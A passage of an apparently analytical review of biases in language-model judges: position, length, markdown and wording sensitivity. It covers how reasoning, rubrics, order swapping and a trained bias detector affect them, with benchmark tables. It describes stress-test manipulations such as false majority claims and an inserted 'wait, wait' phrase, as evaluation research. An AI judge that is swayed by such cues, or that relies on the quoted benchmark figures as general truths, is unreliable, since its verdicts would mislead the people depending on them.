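With the combined prompt, Claude may have called far fewer ties but reversed itself about as often as before. Its ties under order swapping fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and Soumik concludes that stronger prompts make verdicts more consistent. But 24.5 points of the original 32.8% were pairs Claude called ties before any swapping, which the combining rule keeps as ties whatever the judge decides in the other order. Swapping therefore added only about 8 points. Step-by-step reasoning cut Claude's ties in a single order to 3.5%, and if the combined prompt did roughly the same, swapping then added about 9 points. Running the combined prompt in one order would show whether it did.

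The other judges rarely called ties to begin with, and the combined prompt gave them no clear benefit. GPT-4o's ties under swapping barely changed, while those of the other three judges rose by 2 to 4 points. Soumik's text reports a fall for both Gemini models, which contradicts the paper's counts.

A judge can have a low average bias and still reverse many verdicts, because reversals in opposite directions cancel. Let f be the share of pairs on which the first slot wins in both orders, and s the share on which the second slot does. If there are no ties, the judge picks the same answer twice on all the other pairs, which gives each slot one win. Then

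P(first slot wins) − 1/2 = (f − s) / 2

reversal rate = f + s

If f and s are both 0.10, the average bias is zero even though a fifth of the verdicts reverse.

Soumik's counts give a rough idea of f and s on real answers. In the original order, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 214 wins to the first answer and 174 to the second. After swapping, 180 and 166 of those wins remained, so the first answer lost 34 wins and the second lost 8. The same subtraction for every judge gives:

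| Judge | Wins lost by the answer shown first | Wins lost by the answer shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28 | 6 |

This assumes that the first of the two calls repeated the baseline verdict, which is likely at the temperature of 0.1 that Soumik used. GPT-4o's figures also include nine pairs with no recorded verdict after swapping. Llama fits the cancelling pattern well, with 53 lost wins split almost evenly, but the two Gemini models do not. Random noise would have removed wins from both columns in rough proportion to their totals, so the Gemini models' losses of 34 to 8 and 28 to 6 point to a real bias towards the first answer, although position bias was negligible on identical answers.

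Harder questions can make order bias worse. Norman and colleagues measured how often 16 judges changed their verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs with objectively correct labels. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed fewer verdicts on the harder set.

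Other experiments have tested step-by-step reasoning where there was more position bias to remove, with conflicting results. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice exam questions instead of judging tasks, moving the correct option through positions A to D and measuring the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. Adding "Let's think step by step" narrowed the gap for six of eight models, including Qwen3-235B, a large open model, where it fell from 12.1 points to 2.7. The other two models had the smallest gaps at the start. GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4.

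*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for four small models making choices that reveal their attitude to risk. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimated position bias grew for three of them, rising from 0.172 to 2.628 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen 3 8B it changed direction, from 0.305 to −1.141. When Li and colleagues tested the same model, reasoning narrowed the gap slightly, from 6.6 points to 5.0. The type of task may explain the difference. A model can work out the correct answer to an exam question wherever that answer appears, but reasoning about a matter of preference can justify either option. Many of the pairs that judges compare are closer to matters of preference.

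Even on judging tasks, the result depends on what the judge has to produce. Wang and colleagues measured the average gap between a judge's verdicts in the two orders on MT-Bench as well as RewardBench. These are the MT-Bench results:

| Judge | Choosing between two, with reasoning | Choosing between two, without | Scoring both answers, with reasoning | Scoring both answers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
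| GPT-4o | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.211 | 0.148 |

Reasoning reduced the average gap when the judges chose a winner and increased it when they scored both answers. But GPT-4o's average squared gap rose from 0.056 to 0.100 with reasoning even when it chose a winner, as it had on RewardBench.

### Length

Soumik used two kinds of pair to separate length from quality. An expansion pair compares a short answer, averaging 64 words, with a padded version of about 178 words, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash added elaboration but no new facts. A truncation pair compares a full answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer answer is more complete.

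In truncation pairs, a judge that simply favours length and one that attends to quality both pick the longer, complete answer. Expansion pairs distinguish them, because the first judge still picks the longer answer while the second calls a tie or prefers the shorter one. Truncation pairs help detect a judge that looks unbiased on expansion pairs only because it ignores differences in content.

All five judges passed that check, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time at baseline. Their scores on the 50 expansion pairs varied much more. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

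| Judge | Baseline | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With step-by-step reasoning, four judges shifted towards the longer answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change. Most of the shifts are small enough to be chance with 50 pairs. GPT-4o shifted the most, by a net 15 pairs, and went from nearly neutral to favouring padding. Claude started with a mild preference for short answers, so its shift brought it closer to neutral. None of the strategies reduced verbosity bias in every judge. Order swapping cannot directly reduce it, because the longer answer is still longer in the other slot.

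Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. This is plausible because a judge that must list each answer's merits finds more to list in a longer one. The combined prompt also asks for a completeness score.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a similar effect in tests of social bias, where the options differed by characteristics such as race or religion instead of length. Reasoning strengthened models' preferences when they had to choose directly between two options, but it made little difference on two of the benchmarks when they considered each option alone. Both studies give reason to check whether reasoning amplifies a preference in pairwise comparison, though neither shows that it always does.

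In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik corrected the scores by counting which answer was actually longer, but in those pairs the longer answer was not the padded one. Soumik also writes in one passage that all the judges preferred concise answers, which contradicts the clearly positive scores for three of the five judges in the paper's table.

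Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had the highest score in Soumik's test. On ordinary MT-Bench answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The two tests are not directly comparable, because ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, while Soumik's expansion pairs were meant to add length without new facts. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that verbosity bias is solved. They also switched off the newer models' built-in reasoning, so their results do not show how reasoning would affect the bias.

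### Formatting

The largest bias in Soumik's comparison was a preference for markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each of the 50 test pairs presented the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. At baseline, the scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

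Step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.60. If the runs were independent, each drop would have a standard error of about 0.1, so these reductions are only suggestive. Most of the benefit disappeared with the combined prompt, under which Claude scored 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. That prompt's rubric includes a score for clarity, which may reward headings and bullet points, but the experiment did not isolate that effect.

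Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not necessarily a bias. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs, without knowing in advance which slot held the markdown. They chose markdown 57% of the time, a score of 0.14. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two people are too few to represent readers in general, especially as they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, the small sample does not easily explain the gap between them and the Gemini models, which chose markdown at least 90% of the time.

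The preference for markdown also varied by topic. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time on maths and reasoning questions, but on creative writing Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. Human readers might also prefer a formatted proof, but the human sample is too small to tell.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) avoids this question by giving the incorrect answer professional formatting, such as typeset equations and step headings, and leaving the correct answer in plain text, so a judge that chooses the formatted answer is wrong. For pipelines that compare models with different formatting habits, Soumik recommends converting the answers to the same format before judging. This removes the formatting difference, whereas reasoning left Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a strong preference for formatted answers.

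### Agreement with human labels

Less bias is useful only if the verdicts stay accurate. This table shows the percentage of the 400 MT-Bench comparisons on which each judge matched the human label.

| Judge | Baseline | Step by step | Rubric | Order swapping | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
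| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement by 7.2 points and barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. With 400 comparisons, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 4 or 5 points, so it may have missed small real gains for the other judges. Reasoning corrected 62 of Claude's wrong verdicts but also made 33 correct ones wrong.

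Ties affect these figures because the human label was a tie on 97 of the 400 comparisons, and a judge scored a point only for matching the label exactly. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude called 14 ties, so at least 247 of its 261 correct verdicts came from the 303 comparisons with a human winner. It therefore picked the winner in at least 81.5% of those comparisons, well above its overall accuracy of 65.2%.

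On LLMBar, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, the largest gain from reasoning in the study. In every LLMBar pair, one answer is better, so a tie is always wrong. If Claude's baseline prompt produced many ties on LLMBar, as it did on MT-Bench, part of the gain may come from making Claude pick a winner.

The paper reports in some passages that three MT-Bench improvements survive a correction for running 20 comparisons, and in others that only two do. The discrepancy seems to come from using two statistical tests. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning passes the corrected threshold of about 0.003 in a regression covering all the strategies (p = 0.0009) but not in a direct before-and-after test (p = 0.004). The gains from the combined prompt for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash pass in both tests.

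The benefit of reasoning also depends on what the prompt contains. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score single answers with and without reasoning, and compared the average of five scores with human ratings. When the prompt included a reference answer and descriptions of what each score meant, the correlation was 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without. When it included neither, the correlation was 0.487 with reasoning and 0.422 without. Reasoning made up for only a small part of the correlation lost by omitting that material.

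*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate research agents, found that reasoning added to the benefit of a rubric mainly when stronger judges assessed final reports. Results were mixed when judges had to follow an agent's steps. Given these results and Soumik's, the effect of reasoning on a new judge is hard to predict without testing.

### Why order swapping discards correct verdicts

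Order swapping raised agreement slightly on MT-Bench but lowered accuracy for every judge on LLMBar. These are the LLMBar results, in percent:

| Judge | Baseline | Step by step | Rubric | Order swapping | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 70.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
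| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

The losses from order swapping run from 1.5 to 11.1 points, although Soumik's text puts them as high as 13. They follow from the combining rule. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in both orders on a share a of the pairs, and only in the original order on a share m. Then

accuracy in the original order = a + m

accuracy after swapping = a

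On the pairs in m, the judge was right the first time and wrong or undecided the second, so the rule replaces a correct verdict with a tie. It never turns a wrong verdict into a correct one, because LLMBar has no pairs for which a tie is the correct verdict. For GPT-4o, m was about 11% of the pairs.

Swapping does not make the judge worse. If a tie earned half a point, a judge that always chose a winner would score the same after swapping as its average over the two orders. Soumik counts ties as errors because many pipelines need a definite verdict. A pipeline that can send ties to a person would lose less, since disagreements between the two orders show which verdicts depended on order.

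On MT-Bench, where about a quarter of the human labels are ties, the same rule can turn a wrong verdict into a correct one. Swapping corrected 31 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts there and made 12 correct ones wrong. Whether to swap therefore depends on whether the data contains real ties. For Llama, the combined prompt gave the best result of the five strategies on MT-Bench and the worst on LLMBar, where it scored 17 points below step-by-step reasoning alone. The rubric by itself had already lowered Llama's score by 8 points, so swapping was not the only cause.

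## Judges trained to reason, and models trained to catch bias

Chain-of-thought prompting asks an ordinary model to reason, and in Soumik's tests it had no reliable effect on length bias. A reasoning model doesn't need to be asked, because its developers have trained it to write a long trace before it answers, usually by rewarding correct final answers to maths and coding problems. This training reinforces habits that raise the success rate, such as checking a step or abandoning a failed approach. Those habits should help a judge when one of two answers is demonstrably wrong. There is less reason to expect them to help it choose between two adequate travel blog posts, because that choice has no right answer of the kind the training rewarded.

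### One model in two modes

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one mixes the effect of the reasoning trace with every other difference between them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), judges that were more accurate on LLMBar tended to flip fewer verdicts when the answers swapped places, with a correlation of −0.957 across eight judges. A reasoning model that is also stronger would therefore probably look less biased even if its reasoning contributed nothing.

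Alibaba's Qwen 3 models have a setting that makes them either reason or answer directly. The weights and the prompt stay the same, so a difference between the modes comes mostly from the reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, has no direct mode, so *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive biases, uses the related model DeepSeek-V3 as a stand-in for one. Even when a model has both modes, it has gone through reasoning training, so comparing them measures the effect of writing the trace but not the effect of the training.

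### Qwen 3 with reasoning on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used this switch on three small Qwen 3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged RewardBench pairs in both orders. The table shows percentage accuracy for each of the benchmark's four categories. The "Reasoning" category means maths and coding.

| Category | 0.6B, off | 0.6B, on | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on |
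|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 | 48.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

For the 4B model, the average rises by about 10.5 points, nearly all of it from Chat Hard and Reasoning. On Chat Hard, the reasoning mode was right and the direct mode wrong on 22.5% of the pairs, while the reverse happened on 4.0%. Taking a majority of three direct verdicts raised accuracy there by less than two points, so extra sampling is unlikely to explain the gain.

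Even with reasoning, the smallest model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, which is worse than guessing. Part of the shortfall is a formatting problem, since with reasoning on, the model failed to give a readable verdict on 7.0% of Chat Hard items and 4.3% of Safety items. If those counted as errors, it was right on almost exactly half of the rest, so the longer reasoning trace did not lift it above chance.

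On safety, reasoning did worse than a simpler remedy, a rubric describing what a good refusal looks like. A judge can't easily work out a policy it hasn't been shown. With the rubric, the 4B model scored 95.3%, against 87.7% with reasoning, and the 1.7B model scored 84.5%, against 71.7%.

For the bias tests, Jayarao and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from RewardBench and ran only the 4B model. These are the consistency rates, averaged over categories:

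| Change to the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.36 | 91.27 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.55 | 91.77 |
| Answer attributed to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.20 | 93.24 |
| Assistant given a demographic identity | 87.80 | 93.19 |
| Irrelevant sentence about an assistant | 89.19 | 93.76 |
| Rejected answer padded | 73.86 | 83.48 |

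Every average improves, but the size of the gain depends on the task. In ordinary chat, consistency under swapping was 95.25 in both modes. In maths and coding it rose from 76.44 to 96.40, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the overall gain. The studies of prompted reasoning found a matching split between exam questions and preferences.

Padding looks like the worst bias in the table partly because it was tested only on the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories. In those two categories, consistency when the answers are swapped averages 74.6 without reasoning and 88.2 with it. Order and padding therefore did about the same damage without reasoning, and reasoning repaired more of the damage from order.

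When the prompt named the source of an answer, consistency on Chat Hard fell from 85.68 to 83.69 with reasoning on, an exception that doesn't show in the averages. The drop amounts to a handful of verdicts and may be chance, but it contradicts the paper's statement that reasoning helped by 5 to 12 points throughout that category.

The larger problem is that some verdicts may have changed by chance. Jayarao and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 in direct mode and 0.6 in reasoning mode, and they did not rerun the unchanged prompts to measure this noise. Their test of adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, gives a rough estimate of it. Adding the sentence changed 10.8% of verdicts without reasoning and 6.2% with it, while swapping the order of the answers changed 16.6% and 8.7%. If the changes from the irrelevant sentence are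 all noise, order accounts for only 5.8 percentage points without reasoning and 2.5 with it. Reasoning still seems to reduce position bias, but more than half of the drop from 16.6% to 8.7% would then come from verdicts that are steadier in general.

The result may not carry over to larger models. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, made a similar comparison. Reasoning clearly helped models with 8 billion parameters. Of the two models with around 30 billion, one did not improve significantly, and the other improved on reasoning tasks but got slightly worse on open-ended ones.

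### Larger reasoning models

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on R1's output. They also tested GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason. The judges compared answers from four preference datasets and answered ten-option exam questions.

The paper concludes that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to claims about what the majority thinks, but its figures suggest the opposite within each model family. Averaged over the preference datasets, the reasoning model R1 kept 76.5% of its verdicts after a false majority claim, while the ordinary model V3 kept 66.5%. The reasoning version of Llama kept 67% and the ordinary one 61%. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, kept 90%, so other differences between models matter more than whether they reason.

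On the exam questions, R1 again resisted majority claims better than V3, but the reasoning version of Llama did worse than the original. The reasoning version's results are somewhat suspect, because before any alteration it scored 75% on psychology questions in the majority test and 9% in the position test. That gap looks more like a fault in extracting answers than a property of the model.

R1 also favoured whichever answer came last. Its average accuracy on the preference datasets was 81% when the better answer was second and 70% when it was first. Wang, Lou and colleagues suspect that training on reasoning traces, which begin with deliberation and end with a conclusion, teaches a model to treat later text as more carefully thought out. To test this, they inserted the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models favoured the second answer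 more strongly, an effect they call superficial reflection bias.

V3 also favors the second answer, and more strongly than R1 does, so this lean is not a clear example of a weakness created by reasoning. V3's accuracy was 89% when the better answer came second and 54.5% when it came first, a gap three times as wide as R1's.

A broader test points the same way. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured twelve biases by the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after an alteration. Five of their judges are shown here, in percent:

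| Judge | Length | Order | "Wait" phrase | Majority claim | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 25.4 | 8.7 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2 | 30.0 | 33.7 | 31.0 | 26.9 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores of the first three judges to reasoning. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model without a trained reasoning trace, matches OpenAI's o4-mini overall, so size or general ability could explain much of those scores. The pattern across biases is more informative. Order affected R1 and o4-mini much less than it affected Kimi, while length affected them much more. The "wait" phrase most harmed Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that does not reason by default. Some of the changes in verdicts are probably noise,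 since R1 went from right to wrong in 444 cases after an alteration but from wrong to right in 222.

Longer reasoning traces also give an irrelevant cue more room to influence the verdict. In the traces that Wang, Lou and colleagues examined, R1 began with its own assessment, noted that the alleged majority disagreed, and gradually changed its criteria until they supported the majority. In another case, when the prompt mentioned that "Answer A will go hiking this weekend", the model used its trace to try to make sense of the hike and then picked the wrong answer. An auditor can at least find the cue in such traces, which was impossible with the short explanations that never mentioned a date or source label.

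*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) is the most recent test and the only one with a rerun. It applied nine of CALM's bias tests to five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and to two models from CALM's original study. After the rerun's changes were subtracted, answer order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the new judges, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Two of the judges required hidden reasoning, which ran at low effort, but the study made no comparison with reasoning off, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning.

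Other biases remained. Judges still marked down the better answer when it had an emotional tone or an invented citation, and all five new judges penalised it for padding. Some of this may be sound judgement, since padding can make an answer less clear and an invented citation deserves distrust. But tests that pad only the worse answer, as CALM's does, cannot detect a bias against padding, because penalising the padded answer leads to the correct verdict. The padding test on Qwen 3 has the same flaw, so part of the rise from 73.86 to 83.48 could reflect a growing bias against long answers.

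### How the bias detector works

If a judge's reasoning can be biased, one remedy is to have another model check its verdict. Asking the judge to check itself has mixed results. When Wang, Lou and colleagues told R1 to reflect on whether it was biased, its accuracy under majority claims on one preference dataset rose from 50% to 57%. A prompt that named the likely biases raised it to 68%. On chemistry questions, the general prompt did slightly better than the specific one.

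Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a separate model for the job, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. It works with closed commercial judges, whose weights users cannot retrain. The procedure is a loop:

1. The judge reads the question and answers and gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the same material, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of the biases to look for. It writes its reasoning, then "Yes" or "No" for whether the verdict is biased.
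3. After a "No", the verdict stands.
4. After a "Yes", the judge sees the detector's reasoning and label and decides again. The new verdict goes back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Training it required verdicts already known to be biased. Yang and colleagues built 500 pairs of original and altered items for each of four biases:

- For verbosity, they took school maths problems with a correct worked solution and a wrong one, and cut the correct solution down to its final answer. The correct option then averaged 2 tokens and the wrong one 139.
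- For position, they swapped two chatbot answers.
- For majority influence, they added the same kind of 90% claim as in CALM, in favour of the worse answer.
- For sentiment, GPT-4o rewrote the correct option of a science question in a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong options in a cheerful one.

A verdict counts as biased if the judge was right on the original item and wrong on the altered one. With y as the correct answer, ŷ as the original verdict and ŷ_bias as the altered one,

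b = Yes if ŷ = y and ŷ_bias ≠ y, otherwise No

Yang and colleagues then had a larger reasoning model, the teacher, explain whether each verdict was biased, and kept only the explanations whose conclusions matched the known label. This left 1,669 training examples, of which 338 were biased. The verdicts for each bias came from a single judge, such as GPT-4o for position bias. Yang and colleagues trained detectors with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on these examples.

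On a test set in which half the verdicts were biased, the 8B detector caught 78% of the biased ones, and 84% of its warnings were correct. Biased verdicts are less common in practice. If 15% were biased, roughly the rate in the sentiment test, the same error rates would make about half of the warnings false alarms. The judge would have to recognise these and keep its original verdicts.

### What the detector improved

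The eight judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B). With the 8B detector, accuracy on the altered items rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points and consistency by 10.9. Consistency here means being correct both before and after the alteration, which is stricter than giving the same verdict twice.

| Bias | Accuracy gain | Consistency gain |
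|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 37.2 | 26.2 |
| Position | not counted | 7.2 |
| Majority claim | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Sentiment | 8.5 | 5.9 |

Both averages are driven mainly by the verbosity items, and fall to 9.2 and 5.7 points without them. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most on these items, from 20.2% to 92.0% accuracy. Each item pairs a correct answer given as a bare number with a wrong answer given as a full solution, so a detector that does the calculation can give the judge the right number. The detector may therefore be helping more by solving the maths than by detecting bias.

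Another experiment supports that interpretation. GPT-4o's accuracy on the verbosity items rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it saw only the detector's label, and to 91.2% when it saw the full reasoning. The full reasoning also helped more than the label alone for the other three biases, though the differences were much smaller. A second opinion from a reasoning model of the same size, with no training on bias, would be a useful comparison.

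To detect position bias, the detector has to predict from one order of the answers whether the judge's verdict would change in the other. Order swapping tests this directly by running the judge on both orders.

### Beyond the training data

A detector trained on such regular material could learn a shortcut, such as that the short answer is always right. Yang and colleagues checked this with new items in which the longer answer or the majority's choice was correct. A version trained on labels alone fell to zero accuracy on the length items. The version trained on written reasons remained accurate, which is good evidence that it learned more from them than the format of the test.

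It also carried over to a new subject. Its verbosity examples were all maths problems, yet on factual questions the 8B detector raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 71.2% to 79.6%. The results were weaker on two outside benchmarks. These are average accuracies for the eight judges, in percent:

| Benchmark and bias | No detector | 8B detector | 14B detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, verbosity | 68.1 | 69.1 | 79.2 |
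| JudgeBench, verbosity | 70.5 | 72.6 | 77.3 |
| LLMBar, majority claim | 69.4 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| JudgeBench, majority claim | 57.8 | 59.5 | 62.4 |

The 8B detector, which produced the headline figures, adds only one or two points here, and it made some judges worse. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fell from 80.7% to 74.1% on the JudgeBench verbosity items. The 14B detector helps much more, although the two detected bias almost equally well on the original test set (82.8% and 81.8% accuracy). Accuracy on that test set is evidently a poor guide to how much a detector will help elsewhere.

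All of these checks reuse biases from the training set, changing the subject, the benchmark or the combination of biases. They don't test how the detector would handle a bias it wasn't trained on, such as the preference for markdown, which was the largest bias in Soumik's comparison. A user could add a definition of that bias to the detector's prompt, and the formatting would at least be visible in the answers. Sensitivity to how the judge's instructions are worded would be harder to catch, because a single verdict doesn't show whether a rephrased instruction would have changed it.

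## How the wording of instructions changes verdicts

Measuring wording sensitivity means testing at least two versions of the instructions and rerunning each one unchanged. Few studies do both.

### Two wordings, each run twice

Bellibatlu and colleagues did both in JudgeSense, with 25 judges and 880 items from collections that already had human labels. Each of the four tasks has five short instructions meant to ask for the same thing. For coherence, one begins "How coherent is the following text?" and another "Score this text's coherence". Both ask for a number from 1 to 5 and nothing else. Each item went to the judge under two of the five wordings, and each wording went in twice. The score is a difference:

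Δ = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical runs

A negative value means that rewording changed more verdicts than rerunning did.

Such a test can easily go wrong. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew, one instruction asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate. Under the other wordings, "yes" meant accurate. The benchmark therefore counted a judge that answered both versions correctly as contradicting itself. Every judge seemed to fail at nearly the same rate, which suggested a fault in the test.

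The new version removes such reversals, but no one independent has checked that the instructions in each of its 40 pairs call for the same judgement. If a judge treats "accurate" as slightly looser than "factually correct", its change of verdict may be justified. The paper prints all the instructions, and the differences look minor.

### How much agreement rewording costs

These are the average losses across judges:

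| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Loss from rewording | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 250 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | Which of two answers is better | 130 | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better fits a query | 250 | 0.034 | No |

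A loss of 0.045 means that rewording the instructions changed 4.5 more verdicts per hundred than a rerun did. The task in the Preference row is the closest to what a leaderboard judge does.

The last column accounts for which developer made each judge. Seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba, and models from one developer share training data and methods, so they may also react similarly to rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by developer when they calculated the uncertainty, which made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. All four losses still differ from zero, but that is a weak test because any rewording that shifts a judge's probabilities at all produces some loss. The researchers also tested whether each loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest they thought would matter in practice. Coherence and factuality pass this test, preference narrowly fails after a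 correction for testing four tasks, and relevance fails clearly. They set the threshold after seeing the first judge's results, and with a threshold of 0.05 only coherence would have passed.

Coherence loses the most partly because it is rated from 1 to 5. A small shift in the judge's opinion can turn a 3 into a 4, but the same shift may not change the answer to a yes-or-no question. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, still about a third more than for factuality. The small losses on the two-way choices may also miss some shifts in opinion that were too small to switch the answer between A and B.

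Even the best judge matched the human coherence rating on only 45% of summaries, and always answering 4 would have matched 35%. When a pipeline scores single answers on a short scale, a one-point difference between two models may therefore depend on the wording of the prompt.

### Why a noisy judge looks insensitive

The subtraction can mislead when two judges differ in how well they agree with themselves. On coherence, the figures for two of the judges were:

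Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.792 − 0.998 = −0.206

DeepSeek V4 Flash: 0.616 − 0.670 = −0.054

DeepSeek's ratings changed on 38% of items when the wording changed, against 21% for Haiku. But DeepSeek also changed 33% of its ratings on identical reruns. The sensitivity score subtracts this rerun disagreement, so DeepSeek seems only about a quarter as sensitive to wording as Haiku.

A simple model shows how noise hides a real effect. Suppose a judge answers yes or no, rewording reverses its underlying answer on a share d of the items, and random noise then flips every answer with the same probability. If the judge agrees with itself on a share R of reruns, then

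measured loss = d(2R − 1)

When R is 0.670, only 34% of the effect is visible, compared with almost all of it when R is 0.998. At the lower R, an effect as large as Haiku's would appear as a loss of about 0.07. Under this model, DeepSeek's loss of 0.054 is compatible with a sensitivity close to Haiku's.

The formula is only a rough guide for a five-point scale, and an experiment on Haiku suggests that it exaggerates how much noise reduces the measured loss. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent Haiku the same items in batches of 50 through an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Haiku's agreement with itself fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its measured loss fell from 0.206 to 0.124, whereas the formula predicts 0.076. The model, items and instructions were the same, so the judge appeared less sensitive only because it had become noisier.

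The researchers do not interpret judges whose self-agreement is below 0.90. This rule excludes DeepSeek's coherence result and ten of the other 97 combinations of judge and task. It also raises the headline figure for average coherence loss, which would be 0.158 with every judge included.

Among the judges that passed, coherence losses ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Size was a poor predictor of stability. For example, three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size.

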